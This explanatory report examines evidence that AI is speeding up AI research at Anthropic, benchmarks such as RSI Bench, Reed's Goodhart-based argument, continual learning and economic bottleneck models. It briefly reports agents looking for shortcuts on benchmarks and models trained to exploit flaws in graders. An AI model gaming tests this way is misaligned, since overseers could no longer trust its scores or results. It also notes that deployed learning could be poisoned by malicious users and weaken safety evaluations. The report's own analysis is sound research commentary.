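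Toner and colleagues arrange the tasks of AI research in ascending levels, from engineering through running experiments and proposing ideas to setting strategy. When they wrote, they knew of no benchmarks for the top two levels. They warn that AI may show little sign of progress in setting strategy until shortly before it can do all of the research, and suggest watching how quickly it advances through the lower levels in the meantime.

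## How much AI research can AI do today?

AI is as uneven at the many tasks in AI research as it is at everything else. It now writes most of the code at Anthropic and has probably helped the company's models improve about twice as fast as they did until late 2025. But models have done badly when researchers asked them to answer open research questions, improve pre-training or design useful new tests for AI.

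### Eight times as much code

As of May 2026, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that Anthropic added to its codebase. Before February 2025, when the company released a preview of its coding agent, Claude Code, the share was a few percent. Anthropic also reports that in the second quarter of 2026 a typical engineer added eight times as much code per day as in 2024. It warns that this figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures lines of code and not their quality.

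Researchers also read, think and talk to one another, so eight times as much code doesn't mean eight times as much research. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher giving a personal view that some colleagues dispute, estimated what it might mean. Suppose that a researcher's output *Y* depends on the amount of code *c* and the amount of other work *w*, and that each used to take half of the researcher's time. A standard economic formula then gives

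*Y* = *c*<sup>0.5</sup> × *w*<sup>0.5</sup>

If *c* rises eightfold and *w* stays the same, output rises by a factor of 8<sup>0.5</sup>, or 2.8. Kwa found that the answer hardly changes under different assumptions about how well extra code can substitute for other work.

A line of code may be worth less than it used to be, which matters more. In an experiment METR ran in early 2025, programmers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines for a task when they could use AI. If the same is true at Anthropic, the increase in code is about 4.4-fold after adjusting for the extra lines. In Kwa's more detailed model, a researcher's output is 1.8 to 2.1 times its old level.

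AI also leads people to do work they would otherwise have skipped. In April 2026, Claude made over 800 fixes that cut one class of errors at Anthropic to a thousandth of its former level. The engineer in charge estimated that the fixes would have taken a person four years. Anthropic would hardly have paid someone to spend that long on them, so although they were useful, they did not save four years of work. Allowing for such problems, Kwa's central guess is that AI multiplies a researcher's output by about 2.5.

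Anthropic's researchers guessed higher. In a March poll of 130 of them, the median answer was that they produced four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true figure was somewhat lower. METR (2026) had found an earlier survey of the company's staff to be weak evidence, partly because of its small sample and the way it framed the questions. People can even be wrong about whether AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. They were using much older models, though, and some had little experience with them.

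More productive researchers still have to share the company's chips. Kwa cites a formula from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour *L* and computing power *K*:

pace ∝ *L*<sup>0.55</sup> × *K*<sup>0.45</sup>

If AI multiplies labour by 2.5 and computing power stays the same, research goes about 1.7 times as fast. For the pace to double, AI would have to multiply labour by about 3.5.

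### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

A second way to judge the speed of research is to look at the models it produces. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) does this with unusual access to Anthropic's private data. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of 2.5 full-time staff at the company from 12 August to 29 October. They held about fifteen interviews and studied data on benchmark scores, computing power, staffing and AI use. METR took no payment, though Anthropic provided its models for free.

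METR concluded that Anthropic is probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not be surprised if the true rate were nearer 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement uses Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score that Epoch AI derives from many benchmarks. Since October 2025, scores on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other companies' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do.

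The scores of newer, unreleased models are evidence against the idea that AI progress jumped once, when Mythos arrived, and otherwise continued at its old rate. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that a single jump could explain the scores of public models alone, but the unreleased models are also ahead of the old trend.

METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI would account for 0.72 of the 0.9 increase. The pace without AI would have been about 1.2, so AI would have made progress about 1.6 times as fast. This is close to the 1.7 implied by Kwa's guess, but both estimates are so rough that the agreement may be a coincidence.

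*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a larger part in late 2025.

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that AI's share of the acceleration is less than half, because experiments also use computing power. In Greenblatt's formula, doubling both labour and computing power doubles the pace, but labour accounts for only 55% of that increase (on a logarithmic scale). Taking 55% of METR's 80% gives 44%. The disagreement is partly about what counts as a cause, since a company has a strong reason to buy more chips when AI gives its researchers more ideas to test.

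Outsiders can't check much of this. Anthropic had the right to redact private information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It told METR that the redactions were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR still published its overall conclusions and described what was missing. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full version might not be conclusive.

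Anthropic's own public estimate had been slightly lower. Its August risk report put the speed-up from AI at less than twofold. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models of mid-July posed little risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic's public figure compares its research with what that research would be without AI, while METR's headline figure compares recent progress with earlier progress, whatever the cause.

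### Why "well-specified" matters

A task is well specified if it has a stated goal and a clear way to tell whether a result meets it. Benchmarks consist almost entirely of such tasks, so an index built from them can't show whether models' improvement is also speeding up on work without clear answers.

The speed-up could easily be smaller for that other work. METR uses benchmarks to measure progress, and AI agents can use them as targets. An agent can try a hundred small changes to a training recipe, keep the ones that raise the score and start again, which is the kind of research AI does best. It can't do the same for business strategy. AI research agents may therefore be speeding up progress mostly at tasks where models were already strong. If so, AI's abilities would become more uneven even as progress on the index doubled in pace.

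METR has begun to test models on longer and less clearly specified tasks, in an update to its time-horizon measurements published on 20 November (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that call for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests for AI, its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

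### Beating a score

AI gets its best research results when someone else has chosen the problem and a computer can score each attempt. Anthropic gives every new model code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code run faster without changing the results. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about three times as fast on average. By April 2026, Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast, though someone with several weeks would presumably get further.

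In another Anthropic experiment, agents studied whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. The score measured how much of the gap a method closed between the weak supervisor's performance (0%) and that of a strong model trained on correct answers (100%). Two human researchers closed about 23% of the gap in roughly a week. The agents designed their own experiments and closed 97%, using 800 combined working hours and about $18,000 of computing power. They worked perhaps ten times as many hours as the two people, and their method did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

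The agents' success is good evidence that AI can produce useful research ideas as well as code, at least when it can quickly find out which ideas work. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it.

A measurable goal is not always enough. On 2 December Scale AI, which sells training data and evaluations to AI developers, published a test of 45 research problems from ten areas of AI development. Yi and Gosai (2026), in *Introducing RSI Bench*, explain that each problem comes with a working solution, the baseline, which the agent has to improve. The agent can use up to 12 hours on an H100, a powerful AI chip, and can check its progress as often as it likes. Scale then runs the finished work on a hidden test, so an agent gains nothing by fitting its solution to the examples it has seen. The score is

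(agent's result − baseline) / (best possible result − baseline)

On one problem, the baseline answers 11% of the test questions correctly. An agent whose solution answers 74% correctly closes 63 points of the 89-point gap to 100%, for a score of 71%. A result worse than the baseline gets a negative score, and a submission that breaks the rules gets zero.

Scale tested 13 leading models, giving each three attempts per problem. GPT-6.2 Astra had the highest average, 29.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 27.4%. Models made real progress on infrastructure and post-training, but none averaged more than 6.2% on pre-training. Some failures came from poor research habits. Agents stopped early, tested the wrong ideas or looked for shortcuts.

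Yi and Gosai conclude that recursive self-improvement "isn't here yet", but it is hard to tell from the percentages alone how far away it is. They are measured against the best possible result, which may be unreachable. If a pre-training problem is scored by loss, for example, the best possible result is zero, which no model could reach on real text. On this scale, OpenAI's whole advance from GPT-3.5 to the model that began to produce groundbreaking mathematics, a fall in loss from about 0.99 to 0.76, would score only 23%, so 6% after a few hours on one chip might be quite respectable. Scores from human researchers with the same time and equipment would show whether it is, but Yi and Gosai give none.

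The averages also include failures that a company would ignore. If three attempts score 40%, 10% and −20%, the average is 10%, but a company would use only the first. Scale accepted only problems that leading models still found hard, which lowered the scores further. But a person had already chosen each problem, limited its scope and supplied a working solution, which helped the agents a good deal. The comparison between areas is probably more informative than the overall score, and it suggests that agents are much worse at improving pre-training than at improving what comes after it.

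### Open questions and research taste

Researchers at the frontier often start with a question and no agreed way to score the answer. Kirgis and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. They gave each question to AI agents, with six days and thousands of dollars of computing power, and asked the papers' authors to grade the results. They call this a shadow evaluation. Because the papers were unpublished, the agents could not have read the answers, and the graders knew the subject much better than an overworked conference reviewer would.

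The agents completed all of the engineering without help but made little progress on the research questions, and the authors rejected both pieces of work. Two cases are too few to show how often this happens. Each grader had also already settled on an approach to the question and may have marked down a different one. Still, the results fit what Anthropic said about its own models in April, when it described its speed-up as "concentrated in engineering execution rather than research judgment".

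Anthropic also has a more encouraging result about judgement. It collected 129 moments from early 2026 when a researcher working with Claude took a wrong turn, such as following a false lead about why a training run kept crashing. It showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better next step. Claude Opus 4.5 won 51% of the time, and Mythos Preview, five months later, won 64%.

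Anthropic chose moments when the person was known to have gone wrong, so these figures don't show that Claude has better judgement than its researchers. A model could beat them at most of those moments and still do worse overall, because it might make mistakes where the researchers were right. The improvement between models is more informative, and suggests that their judgement is getting better on small decisions within a project. Debugging gives quick feedback on such decisions, whereas it can take months to learn whether a whole project was worth doing.

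### Cheap attempts and expensive ones

Agents did far better than two human researchers in Anthropic's supervision experiment but made little progress on the open questions from unpublished papers. The cost of trying an idea may explain much of the difference. Suppose that one in 50 of an agent's ideas works. If a test costs $20, the agent can try 200 ideas for $4,000, and it has a 98% chance of finding at least one that works. It doesn't need to judge beforehand which ideas are promising, because it can test them all. If a test costs $1 million and the company can afford only four, the chance of success falls to 8%. A person who could pick out ideas with a one-in-four chance of working would succeed 68% of the time with four tests.

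If this explanation is right, the agents did well in the supervision experiment because they could succeed even if they were wrong most of the time. Agents do worse at pre-training, where each experiment uses up more of the budget, and worst where no test exists and someone has to judge the idea itself. Nobody has tested the explanation directly. One way would be to give agents and people the same research problem, with budgets for 10, 100 and 1,000 experiments. If agents improved much more than people as the budget grew, their main weakness would be choosing what to try.

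### Tracking the tasks separately

A single figure such as "twice as fast" hides this variation, and the tasks AI does worst will increasingly determine how fast research can go. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026) proposes to track the tasks one by one. The US government's O\*NET task list is too vague for this. The first task it lists for the occupation closest to AI researcher is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which could describe nearly everything at an AI company.

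Epoch's list has more than sixty tasks in six categories that follow the research cycle. One category, running experiments and products, is divided into watching training runs for problems, keeping large chip clusters working, and keeping the service to customers reliable. Epoch split a task in two if AI seemed likely to automate its parts at very different times. It also made especially fine divisions in work that needs taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training recipe, because people disagree most about whether AI can do that work.

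Each task gets a rating from 0 to 5. At 2, AI speeds up parts of the task while a person does most of the work. At 3, AI does large parts under close direction. At 4, it does most of the task from a general request while a person supervises, and at 5 it needs little or no human involvement. If Epoch repeated the ratings every few months, the results would show whether AI was advancing on all sixty tasks or only on those already at 3 or 4.

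Epoch accepts that its first ratings, from June, are subjective. The list also describes research as people do it now, so AI may never need to do some of the tasks, such as writing a memo to summarise results for colleagues, and it may find ways of doing research that aren't on the list. An average rating could mislead too, since 59 tasks at 5 and one at 0 would average 4.9 even if the task rated 0 delayed all the others.

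AI companies could replace many of the subjective ratings with data. Epoch suggests that they sort their internal records of AI use by task, which would show, for example, how often researchers ask a model to write an experiment and how often they ask it which experiment to run. They could also ask staff how much AI helps with each task, not only with their work as a whole.

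## Would automated AI research make AI good at everything else?

If AI could do all the work of designing and training its successors, it would probably soon excel at tasks where a computer can check the results, but it might still be bad at running a company or negotiating a deal. How fast it improved at that kind of work would depend largely on how many real cases a model needs to learn from. If automated research produced models that could learn a job from as few cases as people need, many gaps in office work could close within months of those models starting work. But if models still needed thousands of cases, the gaps would close slowly, one kind of work at a time.

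In *The Goodhart Singularity* (May 2026), Reed argues for the slower outcome. He was answering people such as Jack Clark, who forecast in *Automating AI Research* (2026) that AI would probably be able to build its own successor by the end of 2028.

Reed's objection would apply even if that happened and the self-improvement loop kept running. He accepts that superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything, is possible. But he doesn't think that AI researchers confined to a data centre would quickly produce a system that could cure Alzheimer's disease or manage a Fortune 500 company.

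### Why Reed expects other skills to wait

His argument runs as follows:

1. AI gets good at most things only by practising them.
2. AI companies lack the data their models would need to practise most things.
3. Learning more from each example doesn't help where there are no examples.
4. Simulations can't supply what is missing, because some facts emerge only when real people act.
5. So AI will become good at most work outside coding only as people put it to use across the economy.

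The claim about data depends on the difference between describing a task and recording someone doing it. A program is the finished work, so a model that can predict code can write it, but a book about negotiation contains little of what the negotiators said and did. Reed compares learning most jobs from text to training AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, on chess commentary instead of chess games.

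He also guesses that if the internet had never existed, models' progress at coding would have taken tens of billions of hours of human labour. Ten billion hours is about five million years of full-time work. He thinks most tasks today are where coding would have been without the internet.

Reed's claim about simulation is that AI researchers in a data centre might be unable to tell whether practice was making their models better at the real task, and that some of the information they need may not exist yet. For the second point, Reed borrows an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Buyers reveal what they want by buying it, so nobody can look up the demand for a new product before it goes on sale.

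### Goodhart's law and the rejected code

Goodhart's law is the principle that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". If a government judges hospitals by their waiting times, for example, a hospital can improve its figures by turning patients away. Reed fears that an isolated AI would likewise raise its test scores without gaining the abilities the tests are supposed to measure.

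The harm this does depends on how good the measure is. Suppose an automated researcher trains 1,000 versions of a model and keeps the one that scores highest on a test of business skill. Each score is the version's true skill plus an error, because the test also gives credit for things that don't help in a real business. If skill and error are independent and each follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the winner will score about 4.6 points above average, of which about 2.3 will be real skill. If the error's standard deviation is 3 points instead, the winner will score about 10.3 points above average, but only about 1 point will be real skill.

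So choosing by a bad test still produces some progress, though much less than the scores suggest. Training can do worse, because a model may learn to exploit the test's flaws. In the medical experiment with AI judges, for example, training made a model's answers more complete but less accurate.

Reed's evidence comes from SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. He writes that the projects' maintainers, who decide which changes to accept, would reject almost half of the solutions that "AI auto-graders" pass. The figure comes from a March study by METR (2026). However, the grader uses ordinary software tests, not an AI. Epoch AI explains that it runs two sets of tests, which check that the problem is fixed and that the rest of the program still works.

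Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI-written solutions for METR, without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They also reviewed 47 human-written solutions that the projects had already accepted, and accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided the models' acceptance rates by 68%, so a rate of 34% would become a score of 50%. Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Some were badly written, while others broke other code or didn't solve the problem.

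The study supports a weaker conclusion than Reed's claim that developers can raise SWE-bench scores without raising the share of solutions that maintainers accept. That share also rose as models improved. METR estimates that it rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test scores, but calls this weak evidence because the difference was small and uncertain among models that were the best available when released. The models also had only one attempt, while human contributors usually revise their work after feedback. METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the faults. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025.

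Code review is also a poor example of information that a data centre lacks, because public projects keep years of records showing which changes maintainers accepted and what they objected to. A developer could train an AI reviewer on those records. Stronger models can help repair the tests too. OpenAI reports that some coding tests reject valid solutions because they check for one particular fix, and that such flaws are now easier to detect. Reed's worry is more convincing for work that leaves few records, such as business strategy, but he offers no comparable measurement there.

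### People learn without the data

People learn to raise money for a start-up even though nobody has a complete record of how to do it. They start with general knowledge and a few examples, and improve as they go. So human-level skill can't require the huge record that models had for coding, but models lack people's ability to learn from so little.

Reed answers that even an enormous improvement in sample efficiency achieves nothing if there is no relevant data. That is true before a model starts a job, but once it starts, it can collect data from its work. Suppose a person needs 20 cases to become competent at some kind of negotiation, a model needs 20,000, and each case takes a week. Two hundred copies of the model would need about two years to collect enough experience. If automated research made the model a thousand times more sample-efficient, one copy would need 20 weeks. The data would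 still have to come from the real world, as Reed says, but collecting enough of it would no longer be slow or expensive.

Copies of an AI could also share what they learned. O\*NET lists 923 occupations, so placing ten copies in each would take 9,230 placements, fewer than the number of people many large companies employ. Physical jobs would need robots, and a developer would need a reliable way to combine the copies' lessons.

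Reed doubts that sample efficiency will improve so much. He cites Anson Ho and Beren Millidge, who attribute most past gains in what models achieve with a given amount of computing power to better data, not better algorithms. A model that needs less computing power also doesn't necessarily need fewer examples, so DeepSeek, which optimists sometimes cite because it matched GPT-4 with far less computing power, may not be more sample-efficient.

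Games give more direct evidence, and that evidence has become less favourable to Reed since May. ARC Prize found that GPT-6 Astra used, on average, 51.7% fewer moves per level than the median person in the ARC-AGI-3 games, which measure how much experience a player needs.

A second test, described in Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026), is closer to learning a job. Models played Earthborne Rangers, an obscure game with many rules, 10 or 30 times in a row. They could take notes, and only the last fifth of the games counted towards their scores. In July 2026, those scores were roughly flat however many games the models played, and far below an expert's 20 objectives out of 21. The models went for objectives without first dealing with the hazards around them, and seldom tried a different set of cards. Epoch concluded that models were still fairly limited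 by what their training had covered.

Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* compares a model's score after eight practice games with its score after none. In July, practice either made no difference or lowered scores. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 had achieved five more objectives with practice than without in one version of the test, and other leading models two or three more. Since the release of GPT-6 Astra, leading models have scored above the median human player on average, though the human figure is rough because it is based on the thirteen people who completed the trial.

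Epoch AI describes the improvement in learning as modest. Models may also have practised similar games in training, and a game with fixed rules gives clearer feedback than most jobs. Still, three months is a short time for a weakness to start shrinking, and the models improved without being given records of experts playing this game.

### Could automated researchers invent continual learning?

If automated researchers found a reliable way for models to keep learning after release, AI companies wouldn't have to teach them every job in advance. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel argued that either models will soon learn on the job, which would make today's training on particular software pointless, or they won't, and human-level AI is not imminent. But training in advance can still help a model that learns on the job, as medical school helps doctors.

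Reed doubts that researchers in a data centre could invent such a method, because they would need a wide variety of real problems, as evolution had, to tell which learning algorithm was best. But the problems may only need to be unfamiliar and learnable, and people can already make such problems. Asawa and colleagues built six kinds of task, each with a hidden pattern that a model can't know from its training but can discover as it works. In one, the model plays poker against opponents with particular habits. In another, it works out which radio channels are in use from 90 successive scans, although some transmitters fall silent for long periods. Each task was checked by two or three specialists, who confirmed that it was realistic and that experience should help.

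Automated researchers could generate thousands of such tasks and keep whichever algorithm learned fastest. Goodhart's law would apply here too, because Asawa and colleagues' tasks last for only tens of cases, and an algorithm that does well over 40 database questions might fail over three years of work in a finance department.

Learning algorithms could still improve a lot. With its whole history in context, GPT-5.4 learned well while conditions stayed the same but carried over almost nothing when they changed. In a task based on medical studies, no system found the pattern that specialists had confirmed was learnable. Asawa and colleagues tested only systems that store their experience outside the model, not systems that change its parameters.

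Changing the parameters might achieve more. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that a model using information in its context mostly recombines ideas it already has, while new parameters could let it form new ones. The main obstacle is catastrophic forgetting. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, calls it "totally curable" in the Sequoia Capital podcast *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*. He has a stake in being right because he co-founded Oak Lab, a company set up to build agents that learn continuously.

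Companies might still hesitate to let a model learn freely from its users. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* points out that malicious users could teach such a model to be racist, and that enough lessons from well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training. Safety testing would also become harder, because the model would keep changing after the tests. Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* explains that testers now examine the same fixed model that users get. A company could reduce both risks by reviewing every batch of lessons before adding it to the model, but its models would learn more slowly.

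### What simulation can and can't teach

Reed is right that no simulation can reveal whether customers will like a product that nobody has ever sold, however intelligent the AI is. Sutton and his co-founder, Khurram Javed, go further in the Sequoia Capital podcast, where they call synthetic data "a big mistake" because they think the world is vastly more complex than any simulator.

But a human manager doesn't know what customers will want either. A good manager knows how to find out cheaply, for example by asking a few customers, or by selling a trial batch and stopping if it fails. A model could practise this in thousands of simulated markets, each with different customer tastes. None would need to match the real market, because the model would be learning how to investigate a market it doesn't know.

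AI can already build simple practice tasks cheaply, so the number of tasks may not be the problem. It is much less certain that skills learned in a simulator would carry over to real customers, who copy one another, change their minds and say they will buy things they never buy. A simulator includes such behaviour only if its designer, human or AI, has thought of it.

Reed compares an AI that leaves the data centre after a year of improving itself to his own experience with Twilight Imperium, a complex board game that takes about 12 hours. He plans for weeks before a game and finds that his plans are useless within minutes. But Reed rarely plays, and an AI could play thousands of games against copies of itself and meet a far wider range of strategies than he ever will. The game can be simulated this way because its rules are complete, unlike those of a simulated market.

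Some fields require very little outside feedback. The validity of a proof, for example, doesn't depend on anyone's preferences. The same is true of much software, and of engineering problems that already have accurate simulations. Reed makes an exception for coding, and mathematics belongs with it. Automated research could therefore take AI far beyond people in these fields without wider deployment.

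### How much does deployment already supply?

Many companies already use AI, so the deployment that Reed thinks is necessary has begun. He accepts that Anthropic learns from using its own products for coding and for some marketing, communications and legal work.

Using a model doesn't automatically produce good training data, though. When a lawyer asks a model to draft a contract, the developer might see the draft and the lawyer's corrections. It won't see whether the other side signed, or whether the parties went to court three years later. The lawyer's firm may know, but it would have to agree to share confidential records. Reed expects organisations that hold such data to gain bargaining power over AI companies.

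An AI company could avoid this problem by running businesses itself. Reed imagines Anthropic building factories and hiring workers to wear cameras and motion sensors. That would provide complete records, including results, but it would take time and a lot of money.

Wide deployment can partly make up for slow feedback. In the earlier pricing example, a researcher had to try a strategy for a year in about 128 companies to get a reasonably clear result. A developer with 12,800 similar clients could try 100 strategies in the same year, far more than an executive tries in a career. But the developer would still have to wait a year for results, and the clients would have to agree to take part.

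Data may also go out of date as AI changes the work, a point Reed credits to the writer Herbie Bradley. METR gives the small example of maintainers, who may change their standards as AI writes and reviews more of their code. If such changes are common, an AI developer will need continuing access to real workplaces, not just one large purchase of records.

### Developing a drug for Alzheimer's disease

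Drug development combines work that AI could do in a data centre with work that it couldn't.

| Step | Could AI do it inside a data centre? | What has to come from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Review the research and choose a process in the body to target | Mostly | New experiments where published results conflict |
| Design molecules that might affect it | Mostly | Measurements of unfamiliar kinds of molecule |
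| Make the molecules and test them on cells and animals | No | Laboratories, materials and time |
| Plan a trial | Mostly | Hospitals' knowledge of their patients |
| Give the drug to patients and follow their health | No | Volunteers, and months or years of waiting |
| Analyse the results and decide what to try next | Yes | The results themselves |
| Win approval and persuade doctors to prescribe the drug | Only the paperwork | Decisions by regulators, doctors and patients |

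Suppose the desk work for a new drug takes three years and the work with laboratories and patients takes seven. If AI did the desk work a hundred times as fast, the total would fall from ten years to just over seven. Choosing better drugs to test could matter more than speed. If one candidate drug in ten succeeds, a company has to test ten, on average, for each success. If AI raised the success rate to one in two, the company would need to test only two.

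Optimists can argue that the information needed for better choices already exists. Biologists have collected a lot of data on genes, proteins and patients, and AI learned to predict the shapes of proteins from existing measurements. More capable AI might find the causes of Alzheimer's in existing data in the same way. Reed thinks the decisive facts are missing because nobody has run the right experiments, and that AI can't learn to predict trial results without data from many more trials.

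The record on Alzheimer's so far supports Reed. Many drugs have looked promising in the laboratory and then failed in patients, which suggests that the existing data leave out something important. Protein shapes were easier to predict because scientists had measured a great many of them and could check each prediction against a clear answer.

However, curing a disease is a much higher standard than closing a capability gap. Human researchers also need laboratories and trials. An AI that chose drug candidates better than they do would have no gap at that task, even if the first cure took another ten years. Reed's argument is therefore a better reason to doubt sudden superintelligence than to expect AI to stay worse than people.

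### Which claims carry the argument?

Even if Reed is right that AI needs practice and that companies lack records of most work, the gaps could still close quickly. His conclusion that they will close slowly also depends on two other claims, that models will keep needing much more experience than people do and that simulation can't provide most of it. The first claim matters more, because a model that learned as efficiently as a person wouldn't need good simulations. Recent evidence has also weakened that claim the most, although only in games so far.

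Each claim is open to a test:

| Reed's claim | An observation that would refute it |
|---|---|
| AI gets good only at what it has practised | A model meets professional standards in a job when its developer can show that it never trained on that job or similar ones |
| Companies lack the data for most work | A developer closes a gap in strategy or negotiation using only records it already has |
| Better sample efficiency won't remove the need for long deployment | A model new to a job catches up with experienced colleagues after about as many cases as a new employee needs |
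| Simulation can't replace real markets | A model trained in simulated markets runs real shops clearly better than an untrained copy does |
| Other abilities have to wait for deployment | Models improve as fast in office jobs where hardly anyone uses AI as in those where many people do |

Researchers could start on the comparison between office jobs now. They would group the jobs by how much people use AI in them, then give successive models new tasks from each group. People use AI most where it already works well, so researchers would have to account for models having less room to improve in those jobs. They would also need experienced people in each job to judge the results, because an automatic grader could bring back the problem Reed describes.

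## What happens while some gaps remain, and how long might that last?

When AI can do most of a job but not all of it, the remaining tasks limit the gains, which can jump when AI learns to do one of those tasks. Forecasts of how long this period will last range from a couple of years to several decades. Much of the difference may come from how many gaps AI has to close before a forecaster counts it as a success.

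### Why the last tasks matter most

Amdahl's law applies to any job that still needs people, not only to AI research. It gives the overall speed-up as 1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*], where *p* is AI's share of the work and *s* is how many times as fast AI does that share. The table shows the speed-up for different values of *p* and *s*.

| Share of the work AI does | Speed-up if AI is 100 times as fast | Speed-up if AI is 1,000 times as fast |
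|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 2 |
| 90% | 9 | 10 |
| 99% | 50 | 91 |
| 100% | 100 | 1,000 |

If AI does 90% of a job a hundred times as fast as people, the 10% left to people takes up 92% of the total time, so making AI another ten times faster hardly helps. Raising AI's share from 90% to 99% would make the whole job more than five times as fast.

Suppose a job consists of ten equally long tasks, and AI speeds up each one a hundredfold once it can do it. The job goes about nine times as fast when AI has mastered nine of the tasks, and a hundred times as fast when it masters the tenth. Mollick describes jumps of this kind in One Useful Thing and advises people to watch the bottlenecks instead of the benchmarks, although he expects little warning before a bottleneck disappears.

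The bottleneck may also move to something that better AI can't fix. Mollick notes that if AI produced ten times as many promising drugs, progress would depend on how fast regulators could approve them.

The formula assumes that nobody can skip the slow step, which is often too pessimistic. A gap holds back the whole job less when people can work around it. In the trial where GPT-4.1 redid twelve reviews of medical evidence, a person still had to ask researchers for unpublished data. A hospital that needed an answer this week might accept a review without those data, though it would not accept a drug without a clinical trial.

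### Weak links in the economy

Economists call such bottlenecks "weak links" and use them to explain why a powerful technology can have a modest effect on growth. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) quotes the economist Charles Jones, who observes that a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best computers of the early 1970s, but its owner is not 100 million times as productive. His example of a weak link is the rubber seal whose failure led the space shuttle Challenger to break apart in 1986.

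Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, build a model of the whole economy on this idea. If *Y<sub>i</sub>* is the amount of task *i* that gets done, total output is

*Y* = [ Σ *Y<sub>i</sub>*<sup>(*σ*−1)/*σ*</sup> ]<sup>*σ*/(*σ*−1)</sup>

The elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. When *σ* is below 1, every task is essential. For example, with two tasks and *σ* at 0.5, the formula becomes 1/(1/*Y*<sub>1</sub> + 1/*Y*<sub>2</sub>). If the tasks are both at 2, output is 1. If AI then raises the first task to infinity, output only doubles.

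More generally, suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of the tasks that now account for a share *c* of GDP, while everything else stayed the same. Output would grow by a factor of

[1/(1 − *c*)]<sup>*σ*/(1−*σ*)</sup>

When *σ* is 0.5, this is the same limit as in Amdahl's law. The table shows the resulting rise in GDP.

| Work that AI does without limit | *σ* = 0.3 | *σ* = 0.5 | *σ* = 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|
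| Software (2% of GDP) | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Cognitive work (a third of GDP) | 19% | 50% | 238% |

Jones and Tonetti set *σ*, the elasticity of substitution, to 0.3, so in their model even infinite productivity in a third of the economy raises GDP by less than a fifth. The result depends heavily on this value, and nobody has been able to measure *σ* in an economy where AI does most office work. The calculation also leaves out how people would reorganise their work around such an abundance.

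Jones and Tonetti's historical estimate is more directly relevant to capability gaps because it measures how much productivity growth came from machines taking over tasks from people. They estimate that if American businesses had given machines no new tasks after 1950, but the machines had kept improving at the tasks they already did, 87% of productivity growth up to 2023 would have disappeared. The figure is rough because they asked ChatGPT to work out which tasks machines had taken over and when, a step they call "heroic".

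They then simulate two futures. If machines improve as fast as they have in business generally, growth rises only from 2% a year to 2.5% by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. It then explodes before 2060, but only if machines can eventually do every task. If 5% of tasks always needed people, automating the rest without limit would multiply output by about 3.6 when *σ* is 0.3. Growth would then fall back to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which might include running a kindergarten or calming a patient with dementia.

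Coey argues in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) that weak links largely explain why economists expect so much less growth from AI than people at AI companies do. The blogger Bayesian Investor, in *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), finds much of Jones's reasoning sensible but expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, partly because automation will come earlier than Jones is willing to imagine.

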